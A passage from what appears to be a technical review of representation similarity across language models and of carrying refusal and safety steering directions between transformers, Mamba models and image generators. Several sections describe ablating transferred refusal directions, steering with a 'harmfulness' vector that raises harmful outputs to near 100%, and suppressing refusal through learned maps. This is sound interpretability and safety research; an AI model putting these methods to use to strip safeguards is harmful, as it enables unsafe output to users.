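| Neighbour overlap | Which $k$ prompts lie closest to each prompt | Rotation, scaling, all distances, and the arrangement of more distant prompts |

An invented example with six prompts shows how neighbour overlap works. For simplicity, each activation is a single number, and $k$ is 2.

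| Prompt | Position in A | Position in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 0 | 0 | Poison, phishing | Poison, phishing | 2 |
| Poison | 1 | 1 | Bomb, phishing | Bomb, phishing | 2 |
| Phishing email | 2.5 | 5.2 | Poison, bomb | Thank-you, cake | 0 |
| Thank-you email | 6 | 6 | Cake, phishing | Phishing, cake | 2 |
| Cake recipe | 9 | 9 | Bread, thank-you | Bread, thank-you | 2 |
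| Bread recipe | 10 | 10 | Cake, thank-you | Cake, thank-you | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, an overlap of 0.83. Unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.4 here.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) calculate the overlap differently in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They divide the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both models. This gives 10/14, or 0.71, for the same six prompts, so values from different studies are not always comparable.

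### A high score can hide one feature

In the example, the models differ only on the phishing email, which model A places with the other harmful requests and model B places with another email. For anyone who wants to move a harm detector from A to B, this prompt matters most, but the overlap of 0.83 does not reveal the problem.

CKA can be close to 1 even when two models' refusal representations have nothing in common. Suppose that each model's activations vary equally along eleven perpendicular directions. Ten of them give every prompt the same score in both models, while the eleventh, the refusal direction, gives unrelated scores. CKA is then 10/11, or 0.91. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so if the refusal direction has a tenth of the variance of each of the others, CKA rises to 10/10.01, or 0.999.

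Real activations are lopsided in this way. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared image models with language models on photographs and their captions. Three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between the image and language models was 0.75 on those three directions alone, but 0.55 when all directions were included. Each model ordered the examples consistently along the remaining directions, so these were not noise, but the image models ordered the examples differently from the language models.

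The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of score. Refusal varies little across everyday requests, so it can have little effect on the result. Angell and colleagues therefore measured overlap on 10,000 harmless Alpaca prompts, to keep refusal from influencing a similarity score they meant to use to predict which attacks transfer. If half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless, the gap between the halves may instead dominate the activations of both models. CKA then approaches 1 whatever the gap consists of, including differences in topic and phrasing.

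### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Despite these limits, much of the argument that models converge rests on such scores. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are moving towards one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of one world, and models recover its structure from either.

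Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. The models that did well on more tasks also had more similar neighbourhoods. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and computed neighbourhood overlap with $k = 10$. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level but far below 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a real difference between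 the models.

If Huh and colleagues are right, their reasoning applies better to harmfulness, which models of any design can learn from ordinary text, than to refusal, which models learn mainly in chat training. They also warn that systems built for a special purpose might not converge.

### Tests and objections in 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that model size alone produces part of the trend. CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and it grows with the width of the activations relative to the number of prompts. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

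To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's prompts so that the pairs no longer match, recompute the best score, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of these results exceed becomes a threshold $\tau$, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

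Koepke and colleagues doubted the neighbour evidence too. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be other vehicles, and two models can agree on them only because the set has no closer matches. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the set grew to 15 million images. It stayed stable when $k$, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the set. The researchers infer that image and language models agree on broad categories but not on finer structure. They also tested 55 language models. The recent ones no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly continued on two language-modelling and common-sense benchmarks.

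Overlap stayed much higher for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Six language models from different families also agreed closely on the order of distances among captions within a category, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. Llama and Falcon Mamba both read text, so these figures are more relevant to comparing them than the sharp drop in overlap between image and text models. However, one of the language pairs in the larger collections was OpenLLaMA 3B and OpenLLaMA 13B, which are two sizes of the same design.

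The other side of the debate holds that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the examples into one network. They found that agreement on these links survived calibration and generally rose with model size. Then they made agreement on length count as well, giving each shared link the weight

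$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's normalised lengths in the two models and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. A link twice as long in one model as in the other keeps half its weight when $\tau$ is 1, and practically none when $\tau$ is 0.01. As You and colleagues lowered the tolerance, alignment weakened and the trend with size flattened. So they agree with Gröger and colleagues about distances, but not that convergence is only local.

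Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions largely because they measure different things. Every minimum spanning tree links each example to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree measure is therefore mostly the same as neighbour overlap with $k = 1$. Adding examples while keeping $k$ fixed shifts the comparison to shorter distances, which explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. This explanation is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' point that full convergence would have to include the short distances.

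Shi and colleagues also tested how calibration affects the trend in CKA. They measured it as the rank correlation between language-model size and the best CKA over layers, averaged over vision models:

| Language model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The pair of layers with the highest chance score sets the threshold, and in the first three families this score grew at least as fast as CKA. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and kept the original preparation of the data, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. At a fixed layer, changing only the normalisation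 of the activations moved the BLOOMZ trend from 0.70 to −1.00. A size trend in CKA is evidently too unreliable to be strong evidence.

Neighbour overlap gives a firmer result if the comparison keeps $k/n$ constant, and it shows that models share coarse structure. They would share much more if their representations differed only by a rotation, which preserves every distance. Shi and colleagues compared pretrained vision and language models and tested whether stretching the distance scale, while keeping distances in the same order, could account for the mismatch. In the typical pair, this explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit already explained, which suggests that the order of distances also differs between models. Two models that differ in most respects can still share a few strong directions, and harmfulness could be one of them.

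These disputes also reveal little about architecture, because almost all the language models in them are transformers. No similarity score, however well calibrated, shows what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on the philosophy of mind to make this objection, and warns that the Platonic hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for representation. It suggests analysing what representations do in a task. For refusal, that means intervening on a direction and observing how the model's replies change.

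### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

A finer comparison looks for the same individual features in both models. The usual tool is again a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Training rewards an accurate $\hat{x}$ and penalises using many features at once. A feature's activity over a text is a list of numbers, so researchers can correlate features from different models without aligning the models' spaces.

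Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. These models suit the comparison because both were trained on the same text collection with the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer, ran both models on a million tokens of web text, and found the most strongly correlated Mamba feature for each Pythia feature.

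An average correlation means little without knowing how well two transformers would match, or how far autoencoders vary from run to run. They measured both:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained again from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 therefore appears even when the model stays the same. Replacing attention with a recurrent state adds only 0.02 to the shortfall from retraining Pythia. Individual neurons, by contrast, hardly matched across the two architectures. Matching features tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV and report the same conclusion.

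This is the best evidence so far that the two architectures learn similar features in general, but it is weaker evidence about a feature like refusal. The nearly perfect matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. More complex features usually correlated between 0.3 and 0.8, and the matched features often shared a theme but differed in how strongly they responded to each example. The search also slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidate features as the retrained Pythia does. Above all, these are small models without chat training, so they have no trained refusal behaviour to compare.

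Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its recurrent state one position later, through a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. They call this the "Off-by-One" pattern and did not see it in the transformer. If chat-trained Mamba models do the same, a harm signal found at the last word of a request in Llama might be clearer one token later in Falcon Mamba. Comparing the two models at the same position could then understate how much they share.

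### Looking for what only one model has

A search for matches can miss features that one of the models lacks. *Crosscoders* address this by learning a single dictionary of features for two models. They combine both models' activations into one set of feature strengths, and each feature has a separate vector for rebuilding each model's activation. A feature whose vector is long for one model and close to zero for the other belongs mainly to the first. But a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more, so ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features and overlook exclusive ones.

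Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the crosscoder's feature dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model. They compared Llama-3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B trained by DeepSeek. All four models are transformers, so although they call these comparisons cross-architecture, the results concern differences in design and training within one family of architectures.

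The second comparison revealed a feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering against it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, although the model then mostly invented the text instead of reciting it. Steering towards it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about this difference in behaviour before the search.

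To check such features separately, they fitted a linear map between the two models and used it to transfer each feature's direction from one to the other. They then steered both models with that direction and had another language model rate how similar the effects were. The copyright feature received the highest exclusivity score, which means its effect did not transfer.

This does not prove that the two models represent refusal differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe copyright refusal as a behaviour that only GPT-OSS-20B had, so the DeepSeek model may have had no matching behaviour for the direction to trigger. They also stress that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have learned the concept without having a corresponding direction for it. Most features in the reserved parts did not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and some did not appear in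 every training run.

A direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) had a working counterpart in another transformer, unlike the direction for one particular kind of refusal. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the sycophancy direction in Llama without the crosscoder, then translated it into Qwen's space through the closest shared features in the dictionary. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced very similar flattery.

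## Carrying a direction from one model to another

The sycophancy direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken translated from Llama into Qwen changed how Qwen behaved, which is stronger evidence of a shared representation than any similarity score. Researchers can test refusal in the same way. They fit a map between two models on prompts that both have processed, use it to translate the refusal direction from one model (the *source*) into the other (the *target*), and then ablate or add the translated direction in the target. If ablating it stops the target from refusing, that would not by itself prove that both models represent refusal in the same way.

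A direction has to be mapped from the source model to the target before it can transfer. Bosco and Srinivasan measured a cosine of only 0.01 between an unmapped source direction and the target's own, and they note that a direction copied from LLaDA into Llama-3 8B without a map did not transfer. But how much we can conclude from a successful transfer depends on the choice of map, and above all on the text used to fit it, because some maps would succeed even between models with nothing in common.

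### Two kinds of map

Let $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the activations of the same $n$ prompts in the source and the target, with one column per prompt. *Ridge regression* looks for the matrix $W$ that best predicts the target's activations from the source's, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large entries:

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert W X_s - X_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = X_t X_s^{\mathsf T}\,(X_s X_s^{\mathsf T} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

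With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. An *affine* map also adds a constant vector, but subtracting one mapped activation from another cancels it.

A ridge map can rotate, stretch, shear or flatten the space. Between two 4,096-dimensional spaces, it has 16.8 million adjustable entries, and each prompt supplies only 4,096 equations. With fewer than 4,096 prompts, some matrix can normally reproduce every target activation exactly, whatever those activations are.

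A *Procrustes rotation* has less freedom. It is the best map that preserves all lengths and angles:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t\rVert = UV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T} = X_t X_s^{\mathsf T}$$

The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of matching directions ordered by strength. A rotation fits exactly only if every pair of prompts has the same dot product in both models, that is, $X_s^{\mathsf T}X_s = X_t^{\mathsf T}X_t$. Bosco and Srinivasan rely on how demanding this condition is. They acknowledge that a flexible map could synthesise the target's refusal direction, but argue that a rotation is too constrained to do so.

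A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free parameters and can map any single direction onto any other. Procrustes gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so Bosco and Srinivasan first rescale each coordinate to the same spread. This rescaling stretches the space, so the complete map between the original activations is no longer rigid.

### Transfer by construction

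Suppose that the fitting prompts include $n_h$ harmful ones and $n_b$ harmless ones. Let $c$ be a list of weights, with $1/n_h$ for each harmful prompt and $-1/n_b$ for each harmless one. Then $X_s c$ is the source's difference in means, $r_s$, and $X_t c$ is the target's, $r_t$. If the map reproduces the target's activations, so that $WX_s = X_t$, it follows that

$$W r_s = W X_s c = X_t c = r_t$$

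The map sends the source's refusal direction to the target's own. This argument doesn't depend on what either model has learned, so it would hold even for a source that had never learned to refuse, as long as its activations for the prompts were linearly independent. Ablating the transported direction would still stop the target from refusing, because it is the target's own refusal direction.

The fit need not be exact. In general,

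$$W r_s - r_t = (W X_s - X_t)\,c$$

and the right-hand side is the map's average error on harmful prompts minus its average error on harmless ones. The map can be badly wrong about individual prompts if the errors average out within each group.

Shuffling the target's activations among the harmful prompts, and separately among the harmless ones, can mismatch the pairs, so that a request about bombs in the source goes with a request about fraud in the target. The group means stay the same, so $r_t$ does too, and a map that fits the shuffled pairs still sends $r_s$ to $r_t$.

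A rotation is harder to mislead, but it has a similar weakness. Take equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, subtract each model's overall mean, and split every activation into its group's mean and a remainder. If $N_s$ and $N_t$ hold the remainders, the matrix that determines the rotation is

$$X_t X_s^{\mathsf T} = \frac{n}{4}\, r_t r_s^{\mathsf T} + N_t N_s^{\mathsf T}$$

The first term comes only from the gap between the two groups. The second depends on whether the models arrange the prompts within each group in related ways. When the groups are far apart, the first term dominates, and the best rotation turns $r_s$ towards $r_t$ even if the arrangements within the groups match poorly.

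An invented example with four prompts shows both effects:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Poison | (3, −1) | (−1, 4) |
| Cake | (−3, 1) | (−1, −4) |
| Bread | (−3, −1) | (1, −4) |

Models A and B represent the same prompts as harmful, but their representations have nothing else in common. For example, the harmless prompt closest to the bomb request is the cake recipe in A and the bread recipe in B.

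- The difference in means is (6, 0) in A and (0, 8) in B.
- The least-squares map from A to B sends $(x, y)$ to $(0, \tfrac{4}{3}x)$. It gets every prompt slightly wrong, placing the bomb request at (0, 4) instead of (1, 4), but it sends (6, 0) to exactly (0, 8).
- The Procrustes rotation sends (6, 0) to (0, 6), which has a cosine of 1 with B's direction.
- The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with A's refusal direction. The rotation keeps that cosine at 0.6. The least-squares map sends the direction to (0, 0.8), which raises it to 1.

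In the last step, the least-squares map sends everything to the one axis it can predict, so it would map almost any direction in A, including a random one, to B's refusal direction.

### Random directions and the choice of controls

Bosco and Srinivasan found a milder form of this flattening in real models. They fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts together to carry refusal between transformers and Mamba models. When they passed random source directions through these maps, some of the resulting directions had cosines as high as 0.515 with the target's refusal direction, about 33 times the typical size for unrelated directions.

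They concluded that a high cosine is not reliable evidence of transfer, and that a random mapped direction is a poor control for steering experiments because it may carry some refusal signal. They therefore remove the control's component along the target's refusal direction before using it. This keeps that signal out of the control but also makes the control uninformative about whether the models share a refusal direction. If the transported direction is close to the target's own refusal direction, and the control is perpendicular to it, the comparison mostly repeats the native experiment's finding that one axis in the target controls refusal and perpendicular ones have much less effect.

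Shuffling the pairs within the harmful and harmless groups is more useful. Bosco and Srinivasan report that held-out cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.17 when they fitted the map on shuffled pairs. But shuffling across all prompts matches many harmful requests with harmless ones, which nearly erases the difference between the target's two group means. Transfer would then fail even for models that share only a gap between the groups.

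Three controls could separate a shared feature from transfer by construction:

| Control | Expected result if transfer comes only from the fit | Expected result if the models share the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the map on harmless text only | The direction works no better than a random one | The direction still works |
| Shuffle pairs within each group | Shuffled pairs do as well as correct ones | Correct pairs do better, at least on kinds of harm left out of the fit |
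| Fit the map on an unrelated concept | The direction works no better than a random one | The direction still works |

None of these controls is perfect. A failure with harmless text is ambiguous, because recipes and travel plans may vary too little along the relevant direction for the map to learn where that direction goes. An "unrelated" concept may also overlap with harm, since text about fear, for example, may mention weapons. Still, a success under the first or third control is much better evidence than a success with a map fitted on harmful and harmless requests.

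### Maps fitted on the concept's own text

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions for refusal and backdoor removal between language models. Bello, Das and colleagues describe this as concurrent work in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). According to them, Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data used to derive the steering vectors, relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. The argument above applies most directly to this setup, and a nonlinear network has even more freedom than a matrix. Still, the trouble with affine maps illustrates that transfer by construction needs a reasonably good fit.

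The effect of the fitting text is easiest to see in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses least-squares maps to carry vectors for eleven concepts between chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. One is a "harmfulness" vector that pushes a model to write harmful replies. Despite its name, it acts more like a reversed refusal direction than like the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, which made models refuse when added.

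Huang and colleagues fitted each map twice, once on text for the concept itself and once on text for a different concept. A classifier then measured the share of harmful outputs:

| Source → target | No steering | Native vector | Map fitted on harm text | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama-2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 → Llama-2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
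| Llama-2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama-2 → Llama-3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama-3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

When the map is fitted on the concept's own text, transported vectors almost match native ones, as the derivation predicts. When it is fitted on another concept's text, the average falls from 94% to 51%. That is still far above the rate without steering, so something about harmfulness seems to carry over even when the map was fitted on other text. But nearly half of the original effect may have come from fitting the map to the concept's own text. Huang and colleagues emphasize the success. Across all concepts and measures, they count only 17 failures in 216 cases with another concept's text, but a case fails only if it shows no improvement over the unsteered model, so a rise to 32% counts the same as a rise to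 94%.

The separate "refusal" vector had a weaker effect. Huang and colleagues tested it with two-way questions and measured the probability of the refusing answer. In Llama-2, the probability was 74% without steering and 89% with the native vector. Maps fitted on another concept gave 82% and 85%. In Qwen2, the native vector raised the probability only from 92% to 94%, and the maps fitted on another concept did not raise it.

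They also tried replacing the map with a random matrix and, for the two Llama models, which have equal widths, using no map at all. In most cases, neither improved on the unsteered model. These controls confirm that a fitted map is necessary, but a random matrix does not send $r_s$ to $r_t$, so it would fail whether or not the models share anything.

The derivation also makes the paper's "weak-to-strong" result much less surprising. Qwen2 0.5B produced at most 54% harmful outputs when steered with its own vector. When the same vector was mapped into Qwen2 7B, it produced 86% or 88% (the paper gives both figures). The fitting text was about harmfulness, so the map should have turned the small model's vector into something close to the large model's own, which produced 88% harmful outputs in the large model.

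### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps on text collected for other purposes. They hypothesize that models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by an affine map, because each represents part of one larger set of features. They tested this by fitting maps between layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. One map was fitted on ten million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. For the chat models, they used a mixture that was one third chat logs.

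They computed a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, transferred it to another model, and had GPT-4.1 rate the steered replies as harmless or harmful. They report that transferred vectors had the same effect as native ones in both directions. However, each point on their curves averages only 15 replies, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The experiment can therefore show that transfer happens, but not that it works as well as native steering.

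The method also has a small flaw. Bello and colleagues add the affine map's constant to the transported vector, but a steering vector is a difference between two average activations, so the constant should cancel. Adding it pushes the target in a fixed direction unrelated to the concept. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used only the matrix for steering vectors.

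Chen and colleagues did not test refusal, but their results help explain when a map fitted on general text will fail. They fitted affine maps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, between models of different sizes in the same family. They then carried vectors that make a model answer in another language. From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the results varied enormously:

| Language | Replies in that language, native vector | Transported vector |
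|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Transfer generally worked better for languages that are common in web text. A map has little chance to learn directions that are rarely active in the text used to fit it, and harmful requests may be rare in such text too. The French result also shows that a transferred vector can outperform a native one.

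Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues computed them at the last token of a chat prompt, and they suspect that the map never learned to handle chat-template tokens because OpenWebText has none. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from chat-template tokens too, so a refusal direction could fail to transfer through a map like this even if the two models shared it.

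The newest test, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026), fitted maps on about 1,000 general conversations instead of web pages. It covered 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's method, MATCHA, learns a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer, with weights that depend on the prompt, whereas most earlier methods pair each target layer with one source layer, usually at the same relative depth. MATCHA then converts the mixture into the target's coordinates using a projection shared by all layers, followed by a small nonlinear network.

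The maps were tested by finding the real target activation closest to each mapped one and checking whether both came from the same prompt. With MATCHA, they did for 81% to 85% of held-out prompts, depending on the relative sizes of the models. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 69% to 76%. MATCHA did worse when each target layer could use only one source layer. Maps to or from Gemma were the least accurate.

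Sudakov and colleagues then suppressed refusal in a model for which they assumed no refusal direction was available. They mapped its activations at the last prompt token into a second model, applied the second model's refusal vector there, and mapped the resulting change back. On three sets of harmful requests, MATCHA produced far more unsafe answers than any other map they tried. The text used to fit the maps did not contrast harmful and harmless prompts, so this is evidence that the models encode refusal compatibly. But the change passes through nonlinear maps and can differ from prompt to prompt, so they transferred an intervention rather than one fixed direction.

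Bosco and Srinivasan also place Cristofano's *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026) among studies that move safety directions within one architecture or between related ones.

### From language models to image generators

The most thorough test with harmless fitting text is also the most unusual, because it carried a safety direction from language models into image and video generators (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026, *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*). These generators first run the user's prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into activations that guide the image model. Poppi and colleagues used the direction to steer those activations.

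They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city sidewalk at night, and the unsafe prompt describes a bloodied corpse lying there. Subtracting the unsafe mean from the safe mean gives a vector $v_s$ that points towards safety. Because the prompts are matched, topic and style contribute much less to $v_s$ than to the usual contrast between harmful requests and Alpaca instructions.

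For the map, they used 27,000 texts from WikiText and from the captions of two photograph collections. They excluded the safe–unsafe pairs, so the target never processed an unsafe prompt during fitting, and they kept 80% of the texts for training. That is about 21,600 examples, several times the width of a typical activation, so even the ridge map could not simply memorise them. They compared a Procrustes rotation, a ridge map and a small neural network. Then they gave each mapped vector $\tilde v_t$ a standard length:

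$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{\tilde v_t}{\lVert \tilde v_t\rVert}$$

Here $\beta$ is the ratio of the typical activation lengths in the two models, measured on the harmless texts after centring. Without this rescaling, steering was weaker and less consistent, since each map shrinks or stretches vectors by a different amount. Rescaling also makes the vectors from the rotation and the ridge map the same length, so any difference between their effects comes from direction alone. Finally, they added $\alpha v_t$ to the encoder's activation at every token, with $\alpha$ set to 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other image generators.

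The main test used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public set that tends to elicit sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate images. Two detectors inspected each picture, and Poppi and colleagues counted it as unsafe if either flagged it. They measured image quality with FID, which compares a collection of generated images with a reference collection. Lower is better. In the table below, each unsafe rate is followed by FID in brackets, and the transported vectors come from Llama-3.1 8B:

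| Steering vector | Flux1-Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 (29.2) | 0.384 (31.5) | 0.304 (31.7) |
| Native | 0.085 (35.3) | 0.163 (34.6) | 0.091 (42.1) |
| Random | 0.281 (31.8) | 0.222 (42.1) | 0.171 (45.8) |
| Transported by rotation | 0.038 (34.4) | 0.087 (43.1) | 0.002 (73.5) |
| Transported by ridge map | 0.110 (35.5) | 0.171 (33.9) | 0.105 (42.2) |

The result for Flux1-Schnell is the clearest. A random vector hardly changed the model's unsafe rate, while the rotated Llama vector cut it from 0.307 to 0.038. The native vector cut it only to 0.085, with about the same loss of image quality. This advantage may depend on the test, however. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, the native vector brought the unsafe rate down to 0.040, and the rotated vector only to 0.076.

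The results for the other two generators are harder to interpret, because damaged images are rarely unsafe. A random vector lowered the unsafe rate by 42% on Qwen-Image and 44% on Z-Image-Turbo, and noticeably damaged the images in both. The unsafe rate of 0.002 on Z-Image-Turbo came with an FID of 73.5, more than twice that of the unsteered model, so much of the apparent safety could be due to image damage.

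But damage to the images cannot fully explain the drop in unsafe ones. On Qwen-Image, the rotated vector damaged the images about as much as the random vector but left fewer than half as many unsafe. The ridge vector did less damage than the random one on both generators and still left fewer unsafe images. On all four image generators that Poppi and colleagues tested, including Flux1-Dev, the ridge and native vectors differed by less than 0.03 in unsafe rate and by about one point in FID. A map fitted only on harmless text thus turned a Llama vector into one with almost the same effects as a vector computed from unsafe prompts in the target itself.

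That result cannot come from transfer by construction, so it is the best evidence among these experiments that independently trained models share a safety-related direction. Adding a random *source* direction, sent through the same map, as a control would strengthen the evidence. It would be a better comparison than a random vector in the target, because Bosco and Srinivasan's random directions moved closer to the target's refusal direction when they passed through a ridge map.

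For video, Poppi and colleagues steered Wan2.2 on 286 prompts. With the Llama vector and a rotation, the unsafe rate fell from about 0.75 at $\alpha = -3$ to about 0.07 at $\alpha = 5$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards unsafe content, so this drop overstates the benefit compared with the unsteered model. It does show that the vector works in both directions, which damage alone would not explain.

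The representation these models share is closer to harmfulness than to refusal. An image generator of this kind does not decline a request in words, and steering its text encoder changes the image it produces. The vector may not even represent a judgement of harm. A corpse and a man lying still differ largely in content, and two models could represent blood and nudity similarly without sharing a representation of what is wrong with showing them. A cruder vector, made by running the names of the six unsafe categories through the target model's own encoder, halved the unsafe rate on Flux1-Schnell to 0.149, but it did almost nothing on Z-Image-Turbo and slightly raised the rate on Qwen-Image. A map fitted on WikiText can also capture how two models represent violence without using any unsafe text, because WikiText contains encyclopedia articles about wars and crimes.

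Poppi and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each category of unsafe content. Using the vector that matched each prompt's known category removed more unsafe images than using the single average vector, with a similar loss of quality. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, and suggests that some of this variation also carries over between models.

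The experiment tests transfer between models with different training objectives, since the Flux models use the encoder of T5-XXL, which, unlike Llama, learned to fill in missing stretches of text. It is less informative about attention. Vectors from Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5-9B also transferred, although the Qwen vector was weaker on Flux1-Schnell, where rotation left an unsafe rate of 0.089. Poppi and colleagues say their source models have different architectures, but they do not say whether Qwen3.5-9B combines attention with recurrent layers, so its success cannot be counted as evidence that a recurrent model shares the direction.

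## Transfer between transformers and state-space or recurrent models

None of the transfers so far clearly involved a model without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan tested three such models, Falcon Mamba, Falcon3-Mamba (a second state-space model, trained independently) and the recurrent RWKV-6, along with the hybrid Zamba2. They transferred harm probes and refusal directions into these models from two transformers, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They conclude that all these architectures share one representation of refusal, which differs between models only by a rotation. Most of the effects they measured are large, but they fitted their maps between models on harmful and harmless requests, so the fitting itself could explain much of the transfer.

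### Moving a harm probe

Bosco and Srinivasan ran each pair of models on the same prompts, 250 in most experiments, and fitted a Procrustes rotation between their activations. They then trained a linear probe on Llama's activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, rotated it into Falcon Mamba's activation space and tested it on held-out prompts.

The transported probe separated AdvBench's harmful instructions from Alpaca's instructions with an AUROC of 1.00. This test is easy because the two collections differ in topic and style. A harder test used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts generated from shared templates, with matching length and sentence structure. On these pairs, a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54, close to guessing, while the transported probe and Falcon Mamba's own probe both scored 1.00.

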